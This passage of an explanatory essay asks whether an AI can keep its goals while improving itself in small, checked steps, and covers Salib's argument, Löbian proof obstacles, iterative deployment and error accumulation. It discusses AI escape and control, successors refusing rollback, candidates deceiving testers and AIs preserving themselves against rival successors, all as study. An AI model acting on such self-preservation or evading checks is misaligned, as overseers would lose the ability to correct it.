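# Can an AI Keep Its Goals While Improving Itself in Small, Checked Steps?

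## What the proposal is and what it has to show

In recursive self-improvement, each version of an AI system helps to build a more capable next version. The mathematician Irving John Good described an early form of the idea in 1965, and it appears in most accounts of how advanced AI could escape human control. A system can change its own code, memory or tools. It can also change its weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and that determine how the network behaves. Or it can train a new version to replace itself. The term self-modification covers all of these, and the resulting version is called the successor.

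A successor may plan and program better than the earlier version but pursue different goals. Goal preservation means that the successor pursues the same goals as the earlier version, including in situations neither has encountered. This is hard to verify because two versions can behave identically in every test and still behave differently elsewhere.

One proposal for how an AI could become more capable without losing its goals is to make many small changes and check each one before adopting it. But errors that the checks miss could add up over many changes. The largest gains might also require changes to the system's architecture or training method so large that the old version's tests and explanations may not apply to the new one.

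### Why the two aims conflict

An AI that runs a factory with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible has a reason to improve itself, because a more capable version would make more of them. Almost any other goal would give it the same reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a small set of subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, helps with nearly every final goal.

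The factory AI also has a reason to keep its goal. If a later version collected stamps, the world would hold fewer paper clips, and the present version judges the future by how many paper clips it contains. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will therefore tend to preserve its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) put this argument into mathematical form and found that it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent foresees how a change to itself will affect its later behaviour. Without that foresight, it could damage its goals by accident. The second is that it scores the future by the goals it has now. If it used whatever goals it would have by then, it could score very well by switching to a trivially easy one.

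An AI can satisfy both reasons at once if it knows what its successor will pursue, but the two can conflict if it is unsure. Suppose the factory AI expects to make 100 million clips if it stays as it is, 1,000 million if it creates a successor with the same goal, and none if the successor has a different goal. If p is the probability that the goal survives, the change increases the expected number of clips when 1,000p is greater than 100, which means p is above 10 percent. If the change would raise output by only 5 percent, 105p must be greater than 100, so p must be above about 95 percent. The smaller the improvement, the surer the AI has to be that its goal will survive, and a large improvement can be worth making even when the goal will probably be lost.

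### Salib's argument that an AI would decline

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, drew a stronger conclusion from the same conflict. Salib took the usual argument for why highly capable AI endangers people and put an AI in the place of the people. Alignment, the task of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend, is hard. An AI that cannot align its successor risks creating a rival that is better than it is at getting resources and that may destroy it. An AI that understands this has good reason to leave itself alone. (Salib treats words like "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act, and the argument needs no more than that.)

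Salib doubts that an AI could preserve its goal simply by handing it to its successor. Suppose that training rewarded a first system, AI1, for making paper clips. The reward formula is code, so AI1 can use it to train a second system, AI2. If the formula credits each system only with its own clips, the two are competitors. If they share one formula, or if AI1 retrains itself and so becomes AI2, their goals can still differ, because what a system learns to pursue need not match the formula that trained it. AI1 may have come to value bending metal into clip shapes, while AI2, looking for more efficient methods, may discover casting and come to value that. The factory would then make more clips, but without the bending that AI1 values.

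Researchers have observed such mismatches, which they call goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment that always held more chests than keys. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The experiment shows that learned goals can differ from intended ones. The small-step proposal, however, depends on how far a further round of training would move a goal that a system already has, which the experiment does not measure.

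Salib also considers ways AI1 could improve without retraining. It could make millions of exact copies of itself, but if its goal refers to itself ("maximise the metal that AI1 bends"), each copy would compete with it, and large groups often behave in ways that no member intends. AI1 could also run on faster hardware, which Salib regards as fairly low in risk, though a mind that ran much faster would face different opportunities and trade-offs and might develop different priorities.

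On this account, whether an AI declines to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk and aligning a successor. Salib expects recognising the risk to come first and alignment last, and therefore predicted that progress would level off around human level, at least if the AIs had a say. So far, developers decide whether to improve AIs. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its AI agents do three days' work for every one that its human researchers do. But people assign that work, so it is weak evidence about what an AI would do if it could choose.

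The argument is strongest against a single large leap with an unpredictable result. Even then, going by the arithmetic above, an AI might accept poor odds if it stood to gain enormously. It might also accept them if it expected its developers to replace it anyway, as several readers argued when Salib posted a shorter version online.

### Undoing changes, and choosing safe ones

Salib's paper does not consider a long series of small, checked changes, but a reader raised a similar idea on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. The reader asked whether an AI could change itself incrementally, test each change, keep backups and undo whatever went wrong. Salib replied that a successor with new goals would want to keep them and would refuse to go back. Salib allowed that an AI might be able to predict a shift in its values just before it happened and stop there, but doubted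 that this would work unless the AI had solved interpretability (reading from a network's weights what the network is doing) and could watch the relevant weights closely.

The point about going back applies only if the successor controls the backups. A developer, or the earlier version, could test a candidate in isolation before deciding whether to adopt it. The candidate's preferences would then matter only if it could deceive the tester or escape. Salib's point about prediction is harder to answer. A check has to detect a change in goals while the change is still small and before it is visible in ordinary use. Behavioural tests can detect some of these changes without anyone reading the weights, but how much they miss is an empirical question.

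Other readers listed improvements that seemed unlikely to disturb goals at all:

- faster processors and more memory
- a calculator or a search engine attached to the system
- better knowledge of the world
- narrow AI systems that serve as tools
- copies that the AI deletes after each task and that may not copy themselves

One reader added that an AI might start with the safest of these changes and use the intelligence it gained to prove that deeper changes were safe. Salib agreed that some changes carry less risk, though it is hard to be certain which, but said the safer ones are also less likely to transform what a system can do. Salib then suggested reserving the term self-improvement for changes that could plausibly alter goals in unplanned ways. This defends the argument by limiting it to those riskier changes. An AI may well decline them, but how far it could improve through the others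 remains an open question.

### The proposal and its early statement

The proposal is to improve an AI through a series of small steps rather than one large change, producing versions V0, V1, V2 and so on up to Vn. Each step consists of a small change and a check, which may be a proof, a test or a review. The current version or its developers make the change to produce a candidate. If the candidate passes the check, it becomes the next version. If it fails, the current version stays. The hope is that Vn will be far more capable than V0 and still pursue the same goals. The failure to avoid is drift, a growing difference between the goals of the current version and those of the first.

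Small steps have one clear advantage over the leap Salib had in mind. AI1 could not pass its learned goals to a newly trained successor because it could not find them among billions of weights. A small edit leaves most of the system in place, so whatever encodes the goals may carry over without anyone having to find it. However, "small" is ambiguous. A change to a few weights can have a large effect on behaviour, and one that barely affects ordinary behaviour may still change what the system does in a rare and important case.

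The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced incremental self-improvement as a paradigm for systems that learn from reward in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1995). Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber proposed an early version with safety as its purpose in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). They wrote that self-modifications must be "fine-grained, tentative, additive, reversible, and rated over time". They offered this as an alternative to systems such as the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. They argued that a proof holds only under its assumptions, and that assumptions about the real world are always incomplete. They also asked what a proof would be worth if the goal it protected were itself mistaken.

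In the proposed design, called experience-based AI, a system stores what it knows in very small units called granules, and it learns by adding and deleting them. A new granule starts with very low confidence and can at first only make predictions. If it predicts well, its confidence rises, and it can then help choose subgoals and so influence what the system does. Granules that predict badly disappear, often without ever having affected behaviour. The system cannot modify the part that turns its requirements into subgoals, but the people responsible for it can revise the requirements at any time. They also test the system regularly and under pressure, in tasks that bring it close to violating its constraints, before it becomes powerful or able to deceive them.

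Steunebrink and colleagues explicitly assumed that the world is not "too deceptive and adversarial", particularly early on, when a teacher and guardian should be present. A year later, in a set of workshop slides titled *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) added that the system's ethical values have to become stable before it is able to stop people from switching it off.

The design does not transfer easily to the neural networks that now dominate AI. It protects goals by keeping them separate from knowledge and by holding back new knowledge until experience supports it. A neural network mixes goals and knowledge in the same weights, and updating those weights affects behaviour at once. The 2016 paper contains no experiments, although it cites an existing system, AERA, as a proof of concept. It is better read as a list of what a safe step would need than as evidence that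 such steps are available.

### Iterative deployment

AI developers have their own version of the idea, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, to arrive in a single jump. It now treats the first such system as one point in a series. If progress is continuous, experience with the current system is the best preparation for the next. But OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms".

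OpenAI restated the principle in July 2026, after limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed failures that tests had missed. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that a developer therefore also needs close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene and the ability to pause or return to an earlier state. These measures add a second line of defence to the check. Relying on them means that part of the checking takes place after a model is in use, which is tolerable only while failures are small enough to survive and reverse.

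Later in the year, developers began to put checks and delays at earlier points. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.) In November, the company's leaders proposed that developers be required to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones.

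Iterative deployment resembles the series from V0 to Vn, but people decide whether to adopt each successor. They want it to have the goals they intended, which may not be the goals the last model had. They also consider misuse and effects on society. Consecutive releases can also differ a great deal, so a steady release schedule does not guarantee small steps.

### Four conditions

For the proposal to work, four things have to be true. Different kinds of evidence bear on each.

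| Condition | How it could fail | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes move goals little | A minor edit or a short round of training changes behaviour far outside its subject | Experiments that change a model once and compare it before and after |
| Checks catch harmful changes | The tests miss the situations that matter, or the candidate behaves well only when it detects a test | Proofs about idealised agents; experiments on single steps; the record of released models |
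| Leftover errors do not add up | Each step loses a little, and the losses point in the same direction | Mathematical models; arguments about whether errors correct themselves; experiments on many steps; the record of released models |
| Small steps can reach high capability | The important gains come from redesigns that nobody can divide into checkable parts | Arguments about redesigns; the record of how AI has improved |

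The conditions also interact. Smaller changes probably move goals less, but a developer then needs more of them to achieve the same improvement, and each additional change is another chance for an error to get through. A stricter check lets fewer errors pass, but it also rejects more harmless changes and may block the ones that would lead to the most improvement. Meeting one condition at the expense of another is therefore weak support for the whole proposal, as when a model's goals stay the same in an experiment because the model has hardly improved.

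### What a check compares the successor with

Every check must compare the successor with a reference point, which can be the previous version, the first version or a fixed written standard. The choice affects how much drift can get through.

Suppose an assistant that manages files is tested on 100 risky deletions. The first version, V0, asks for permission all 100 times, and each new version asks one time fewer than the last. Developers let a successor pass if it asks at most one time fewer than the version they compare it with. If they compare each successor with the previous version, every successor passes, and V20 deletes files without permission in 20 of the 100 cases. If they compare each successor with V0, V1 passes and V2 fails. V1 would already fail under a written rule that the assistant must always ask before deleting a file.

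The previous version looks like the worst standard, but the others become harder to apply as capabilities grow. Suppose that V5 can also make payments. V0 never made any, so the developers have no earlier behaviour to compare with V5's, and a rule about deleting files does not cover payments. The developers can extend the rule, but then the standard is no longer fixed, and they may drift along with the system. OpenAI invites public comment on future versions of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, so its written standard changes too.

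A fixed reference point also preserves mistakes. If V0 had a flaw in its goals, checking each version perfectly against V0 would carry the flaw through to Vn, which is why Steunebrink and colleagues wanted people to be able to revise the requirements as they learned more. One answer is to require every version to stay corrigible, meaning that it accepts, and helps with, correction by the people responsible for it. If V0 is corrigible and the checks preserve this, people can still repair other errors at V20, but if corrigibility itself drifts, they may be unable to repair anything else.

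## Proofs that a modified agent will keep its goals

The strictest possible check on a candidate is a formal proof that it will keep the current version's goals. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a short program can verify it line by line. A proof can cover every situation its axioms describe, whereas tests only sample a system's behaviour. Proofs would also stop leftover errors from adding up. If each step provably preserves some property exactly, the millionth version will have that property as long as the first did.

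Such a proof requires expressing the goal, the machine and the relevant facts about the world in mathematics. If the successor will act on proofs, the current version also has to reason about how reliable those proofs are, which is very hard for a formal system.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that works through possible rewrites and proofs about them. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, the resources its actions use, and the rewards they bring. The axioms also define the machine's goal as a utility function u, typically the total reward it can expect over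 the rest of its life.

Before it adopts a rewrite, the machine must prove this statement:

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current code)

To justify a rewrite, the machine must compare it with everything its current code might do later, including finding a better rewrite. Before switching to a faster sorting routine, for example, it would have to prove that the time saved is worth more than the resources the switch uses, and that it would not do better by searching a little longer for an even faster routine. This requirement let Schmidhuber show that any rewrite the machine adopts is the best available given its axioms and resources, not merely an improvement.

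The machine could even rewrite its utility function. But it judges every rewrite by its current utility function, so it would adopt a new goal only if it could prove that doing so served the old one. The second of the two assumptions that Everitt and colleagues identified is therefore built into the machine's code.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because it needs axioms that describe its environment. A warehouse robot would need axioms about floors, forklifts and people, and weaker axioms would let it prove less. The search for proofs is another obstacle, because the time needed to find a proof by brute force grows exponentially with the proof's length. Schmidhuber's searcher is faster because it tests short programs that generate proofs, but its efficiency guarantee ignores constant factors that can be huge.

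Schmidhuber accepted that the machine would have to ignore any improvement whose value it could not prove within its limits of time and memory. He defended this by saying that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But AI developers adopt almost every change to their models based on tests, without proof. A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, also rewrites itself but uses tests instead of proofs.

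Schmidhuber's optimality result also applies only if the machine finds a proof. It does not show that the machine will find one, and for an important kind of rewrite, a proof may not exist.

### The Löbian obstacle

The difficult rewrites create a successor that will make its own decisions by the same standard of proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, analysed these rewrites in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted an agent that would approve a very similar agent, which would approve another, much as identical tiles cover a floor. They met an obstacle that comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

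Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. An example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the statement φ. "□φ" is a statement within T meaning that φ has a proof in T. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. This is surprising, because mathematicians who use ZFC assume that whatever it proves is true. But that assumption comes from outside ZFC. If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T contains no contradiction, and if T proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

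The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Assume that T ⊢ (□φ → φ).

1. Construct a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then φ". In symbols, L ↔ (□L → φ).
2. If L has a proof, so does "□L → φ". T can also prove that L has a proof, because checking one is mechanical. Together these give a proof of φ, so T ⊢ (□L → □φ).
3. By the assumption, □φ implies φ. So T ⊢ (□L → φ).
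4. The statement in step 3 is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T can therefore also prove □L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give T ⊢ φ.

Now take an agent V0 that acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers a successor, V1, that is identical except for a faster processor. A person would approve V1 by reasoning like this:

- V1 takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
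- Whatever T proves is true.
- Therefore every action V1 takes will be safe.

V0 can establish the first line by reading V1's code, but it cannot prove the second, which would require proving □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a. If T could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove Safe(a) for every action, including blowing up the factory. If T is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it cannot prove that blowing up the factory is safe. V0 therefore has to reject a successor that is obviously as safe as itself.

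A more capable successor is useful because it will find actions that V0 cannot, so V0 can't avoid the problem by working out everything V1 will do and proving each action safe in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes the aim as planning in some detail and trusting one's future self to work out the rest. This is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a report on it, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015).

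A year earlier, Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, had located the obstacle in a design much like the Gödel machine. A capable but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as a fallback, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and if it is invalid, the agent takes the fallback. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent has to prove that:

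- its action really does install the successor
- the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own
- the successor will do at least as well as that fallback.

The last of these holds because of how the successor works, but the agent can prove it only by assuming that T is sound. Adding that assumption to T as an axiom would, by Löb's theorem, let T prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

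In their version of the Gödel machine, the fallback is to carry on as a Gödel machine with the same formal system. The machine cannot prove that this system is free of contradictions. If the system did contain one, the machine could prove anything, so it might accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

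### The button that nobody presses

An obvious response, letting each version assume that its successor's proofs are reliable, can lead an agent to put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares illustrated this with an informal example. An agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that someone will still press it. The agent concludes that it can safely wait, every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

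This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids it because it cannot prove that its later self will be right, so it presses the button at once. The restriction that makes V0 reject a harmless successor also prevents this mistake. A good repair has to let the agent accept harmless successors without letting it put off acting forever.

Using probabilities instead of proofs does not automatically help. Fallenstein and Soares noted that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

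### Repairs and their costs

A formal system such as ZFC cannot prove that everything it proves is true, but a stronger system can prove this about it. Let T0 be ZFC, let T1 be T0 plus axioms to the effect that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same for T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can then approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T0 and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

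Starting at a higher level only delays the point where the levels run out. This is true even of the infinitely high levels that logicians can define, because any descent from one of them ends after finitely many steps. Each successor is also weaker at mathematics than the one before, which is the opposite of self-improvement. This repair works particularly poorly for a small-step proposal, because a trivial change uses up as many levels as a major one.

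Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the sequence of systems indefinitely. In one, each system relies on the next one up. Without further restrictions, the first system, T0, could show that all of its own proofs also work in the next, T1. It would then in effect be proving its own reliability, which leads to a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevented this by letting system Tn rely on the next system only if the number n does not encode a proof that set theory is inconsistent. T0 can confirm this condition for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers, so it cannot show that all of its proofs carry over to T1. However, T0 also proves that the condition fails for some number, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes.

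Their other method, parametric polymorphism, has every version of the agent use the same formal system, which contains an unspecified number k. If k is above zero and the system proves a statement about k, the agent may conclude that the statement holds for k − 1. So if V1 proves that an action is safe for the next k steps, V0 can conclude that it is safe for k − 1. Although people outside the system know that k can be as large as they like, the agent does not, and its conclusions always carry the condition that k is above zero. It is unclear what k would mean as part of a real agent's beliefs.

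Fallenstein and Soares described an endless sequence of sound systems in which each relies on the next only for statements that a computer could refute in finite time if they were false. "The AI never destroys the world" qualifies if the environment is computable, because destroying the world would refute it at a particular moment. "The button will be pressed eventually" does not qualify, because no finite wait could refute it. A goal of maximising total reward can be made to fit if later rewards count for less, since rewards beyond some point then make hardly any difference. Of these repairs, this one best suits a long series of steps because it allows unlimited rewrites and does not require the agent to believe anything false, but it works only for goals that can be expressed as statements of this kind.

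According to *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, parametric polymorphism and a modified form of the endless sequence with the set-theory condition each avoid the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. So the Löbian obstacle does not rule out agents approving similar successors. The remaining difficulty is to find a version that a practical agent could use. Demski and Garrabrant noted in 2019 that the results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any option above a threshold instead of looking for the best one.

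### Can an agent keep to changes that are easy to verify?

In an online discussion of MIRI's research, Fallenstein and Jacob Steinhardt disagreed about whether any of this matters in practice. Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on both AI and program verification, thought that because an AI chooses its own successor, it can choose one that is easy to verify. The AI could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that might occur. A computer could then check whether any sequence of moves leads to a bad group.

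For example, a robot's positions might fall into three groups: open floor, near the stairs and on the stairs. It can reach the stairs only from nearby. If a new controller always turns the robot back when it gets near the stairs, the robot will never fall down them, whatever other moves it makes. The method would reject some safe controllers that are too complicated to analyse. Steinhardt did not think this was a serious loss, because engineers have used such methods successfully on fairly complex systems. An AI could also require a proof that each change is safe.

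Fallenstein answered that the obstacle arises from requiring such a proof. Steinhardt was confident that an AI following this rule would stay safe because changes that are proved safe are in fact safe, but the AI itself cannot make that inference. Fallenstein also doubted that detailed verification could extend over a long series of versions. Version 999,999, which would build version 1,000,000, would be far more intelligent than version 1 and would use design principles that version 1 could not understand. Version 1 could trust version 1,000,000 only through a general argument that each version builds only safe successors because its own builder did the same.

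Steinhardt replied that this was very abstract, and that every concrete example that came to mind from verification work pointed the other way. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, since nobody could yet write down a real self-improving AI. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, but doubted that such reasoning could make an AI sure enough of each change when there were very many of them.

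Steinhardt's method works well as long as the description of the world stays the same. The robot could replace its controller a thousand times and check each one against the same three groups, and no controller would have to rely on another's proofs. But if the robot gains an arm that can open doors, there may be a new route to the stairs. Someone then has to revise the description, and the earlier proofs do not show that the revision is right. An AI that is becoming more capable will keep gaining abilities that may require such revisions.

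Fallenstein's argument is strongest if version 1 has to approve all its descendants in advance. The small-step proposal does not require that, because version 999,999 can help check version 1,000,000 when the time comes. However, if each version controls the check on the next, approving version 1 also means letting it decide about version 2. Version 0 then needs some reason to expect version 1 to decide well, and Fallenstein's problem returns. The problem largely disappears if people, or a fixed program outside the series, control the check. They still have to assume that T is sound, but anyone who relies on a mathematical proof makes the same kind of assumption.

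The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested a similar restriction in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). The successor is allowed to prove theorems but not to act on them, which could mean that the AI can rewrite only some parts of its code. Weaver found the problem much harder if the successor is free to act.

### Checkers that stay outside the system

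Language models can now write both code and proofs, which makes Steinhardt's approach more practical. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes letting programs modify themselves freely as long as each modification comes with a proof. A language model or a person proposes the change, and a small, trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the proposer.

Amin built a working example with Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. The example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and users can change its rules while it runs. A change is accepted only if everything that worked before still works the same way. One accepted change gave a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) multiplies the numbers and gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical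 result.

In the small-step proposal's terms, the original interpreter is the reference point, so a long series of changes cannot gradually alter what the original did. But the rule does not restrict new behaviour, so a change that made (2 3 4) add the numbers and give 9 should pass just as easily. Similarly, V0's record on deleting files does not settle how V5 should make payments.

A related program, *climber*, uses the same method to add axioms to a logic. The proposer suggests new axioms with a certificate that they are sound, and the checker verifies the certificate in a separate, outer logic. The system can therefore prove more after each step, whereas the agent that started with T7 could prove less. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the soundness of the new axioms is certified in the outer logic, not by the system itself. However, the system can only add axioms that the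 outer logic can certify.

### Agents that reason with probabilities

More recent work largely avoids the original obstacle by studying agents that maximise expected utility instead of proving that each action is safe. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when such an agent would have no reason to change how it makes decisions. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance to modify that self, the agent would not prefer to do so.

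Many agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides based on what it now knows will refuse. Before the toss, that agent would therefore gain by rewriting itself into one that pays.

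Demski and colleagues therefore studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. Such an agent pays the $10 and has no need to rewrite itself. If the agent chooses its responses to all situations in a single calculation, the proof is easy, but then no version ever has to trust another. Their more realistic theorem concerns an agent that chooses one response at a time and does not know exactly what it will choose later. The argument runs as follows:

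1. Forcing a later response by self-modification is worth the same as making that response later without any modification.
2. That cannot be worth more than the best combination of an action now and a response later.
3. The agent expects its later self to find its part of the best combination, and it values this at least as highly as if it already knew what that part was.
4. Its later self, following its usual rule, will choose that part.

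So the agent never expects to gain by forcing its later choice. However, the theorem does not rule out a modification that the agent considers exactly as good as making none.

The third step makes the strongest assumption. Demski and colleagues compared it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also allows only small, very simple modifications. Each one changes a single response, always works as intended and cannot lead to further modifications. The theorem is about whether an agent would choose to change itself, so it does not cover the accidental drift that can happen when training changes something nobody meant to change.

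*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends the theorem to agents that make mistakes. If the agent's estimate of how well its later self will choose is off by at most ε, then:

expected utility of modifying ≤ expected utility of the best alternative + ε

Errors in the other assumptions add to this bound without multiplying one another. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the errors are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, a modification can look better than the best alternative by at most 0.04. But the bound covers only a single decision, so it does not show what happens to an agent's goals over a hundred successive versions, each of which might make a mistake of this size.

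The same work shows that the average error tends to zero as the agent learns, provided that its estimates come to match the rewards it receives and certain other conditions hold. The total error can still grow while the average shrinks. If the error in round t were 1/√t, the average over 10,000 rounds would be about 0.02, but the total would be almost 200. One variant of the theorem also requires the agent to keep exploring, and an agent that explores by changing itself could make a mistake that it cannot undo.

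### What the formal goal describes

All of these proofs start from a goal written as a formula. A trained neural network contains no such formula. The reward formula from its training cannot be used instead, because the network may have learned a different goal, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. To prove that V0 and V1 pursue the same things, researchers would first have to find each network's goals in its weights and express them mathematically, which runs into the interpretability problem that Salib raised.

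Developers can more easily prove things about the ordinary code around a network. For the assistant that must ask before it deletes a file, they could send every delete command through a small program that blocks it unless the user has clicked "yes", and prove that no delete command runs without that click. The proof would hold for both V0 and V20, whatever their goals. But V20 could still overwrite the file with blanks, or tell the user that the only copy of a report is a duplicate. The developers could extend the rule to cover overwriting, but to cover the false description, they would need a formal definition of misleading a user and a way to prove that a network never does it.

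## Mathematical models of how errors add up over many changes

No proof yet covers the goals of a neural network, so every practical check on a new version can miss something. The harm depends on the number of steps and how the missed errors combine. We can use a mathematical model to work out what follows from an assumption about the errors, but only measurement can show whether the assumption fits a real AI.

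### Billions of changes or tens

In the online discussion with Steinhardt, Fallenstein described a whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a person's mind on a computer, that tries to become superintelligent without losing its values. It makes billions of changes to itself, most of them small, and judges each one by careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected it to fail in one of two ways. It might break or end up with very different values. Or it might work out how sure it had to be of each change, find that it could not be that sure, and stop changing itself long before the billionth change. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach such confidence.

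Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought it was misleading to talk about billions of changes. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he pointed out that ten improvements of 30 percent each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or more than 13. By then the AI is so much better at designing AI that its earlier work is obsolete, so the relevant number of changes is in the tens. At the same rate, 27 improvements multiply efficiency by more than a thousand, and 53 by more than a million.

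Developers can also collect many small edits and check them as one package. Christiano estimated that waiting for a 30 percent gain before each release would slow progress by less than 25 percent, and probably by much less. If the rate of progress is proportional to current efficiency, the slowdown is about 13 percent, because each package takes 0.30 units of time, compared with ln 1.3, or about 0.26, if developers adopted each edit as soon as it was ready.

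One reader objected that 30 percent is a large gain even for a major software change in machine learning. Smaller gains require more steps, but far fewer than a billion. At 1 percent per step, a 13-fold improvement takes about 260 steps, and at 0.1 percent it takes about 2,600.

Batching reduces the number of checks but makes each one harder, since a package of 100 edits can contain a mistake in any of 100 places. Christiano responded to this worry by arguing that ordinary software updates also contain many small changes but are not almost certain to fail, and that the failures of related changes are highly correlated.

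### How reliable each step has to be

Suppose each of n steps independently has probability p of letting a harmful change through. The probability that at least one harmful change gets through is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np when np is small. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, developers therefore have to keep p to about 1 percent divided by n.

They also need evidence that their check is this reliable. To show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below p, they need about 3/p trials without a failure. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing no failure in N trials would be (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 5 percent when N is 3/p.

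| Number of steps | Failure rate allowed per step | Failure-free trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 260 | 1 in 26,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

A trial here means one change that passes the check and turns out to be harmless. The bottom row supports Fallenstein, because nobody could run 300 billion such trials. The top row is also demanding, because ten real steps cannot supply 3,000 trials. Developers would have to rehearse on smaller or weaker systems and trust that the results carry over, or find some other reason for confidence, such as understanding why the check works.

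If each of ten steps has a 1 percent risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6 percent when the steps fail independently, but only 1 percent when they all fail together. For example, all ten checks might omit very long conversations. All ten steps are then safe if no change affects behaviour in those conversations, but if the changes do affect it, all ten go wrong, possibly in the same way. Correlation makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but more likely that errors will add up in one direction when something does.

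### Three ways for small errors to combine

A step can also go slightly wrong without failing. Suppose an assistant should ask its user before spending more than $500, and each new version introduces a $1 error in that limit. The errors might all raise the limit, or they might raise or lower it at random. They might also all raise it, but with developers removing a fifth of the accumulated difference before each new error. The table gives the limit's distance from $500, using the typical distance (the root mean square) for random errors.

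| Pattern | After 1 step | After 10 | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction every time | $1 | $10 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Random direction | $1 | $3 | $10 | $100 |
| Same direction, partly corrected | $1 | $4.46 | $5 | $5 |

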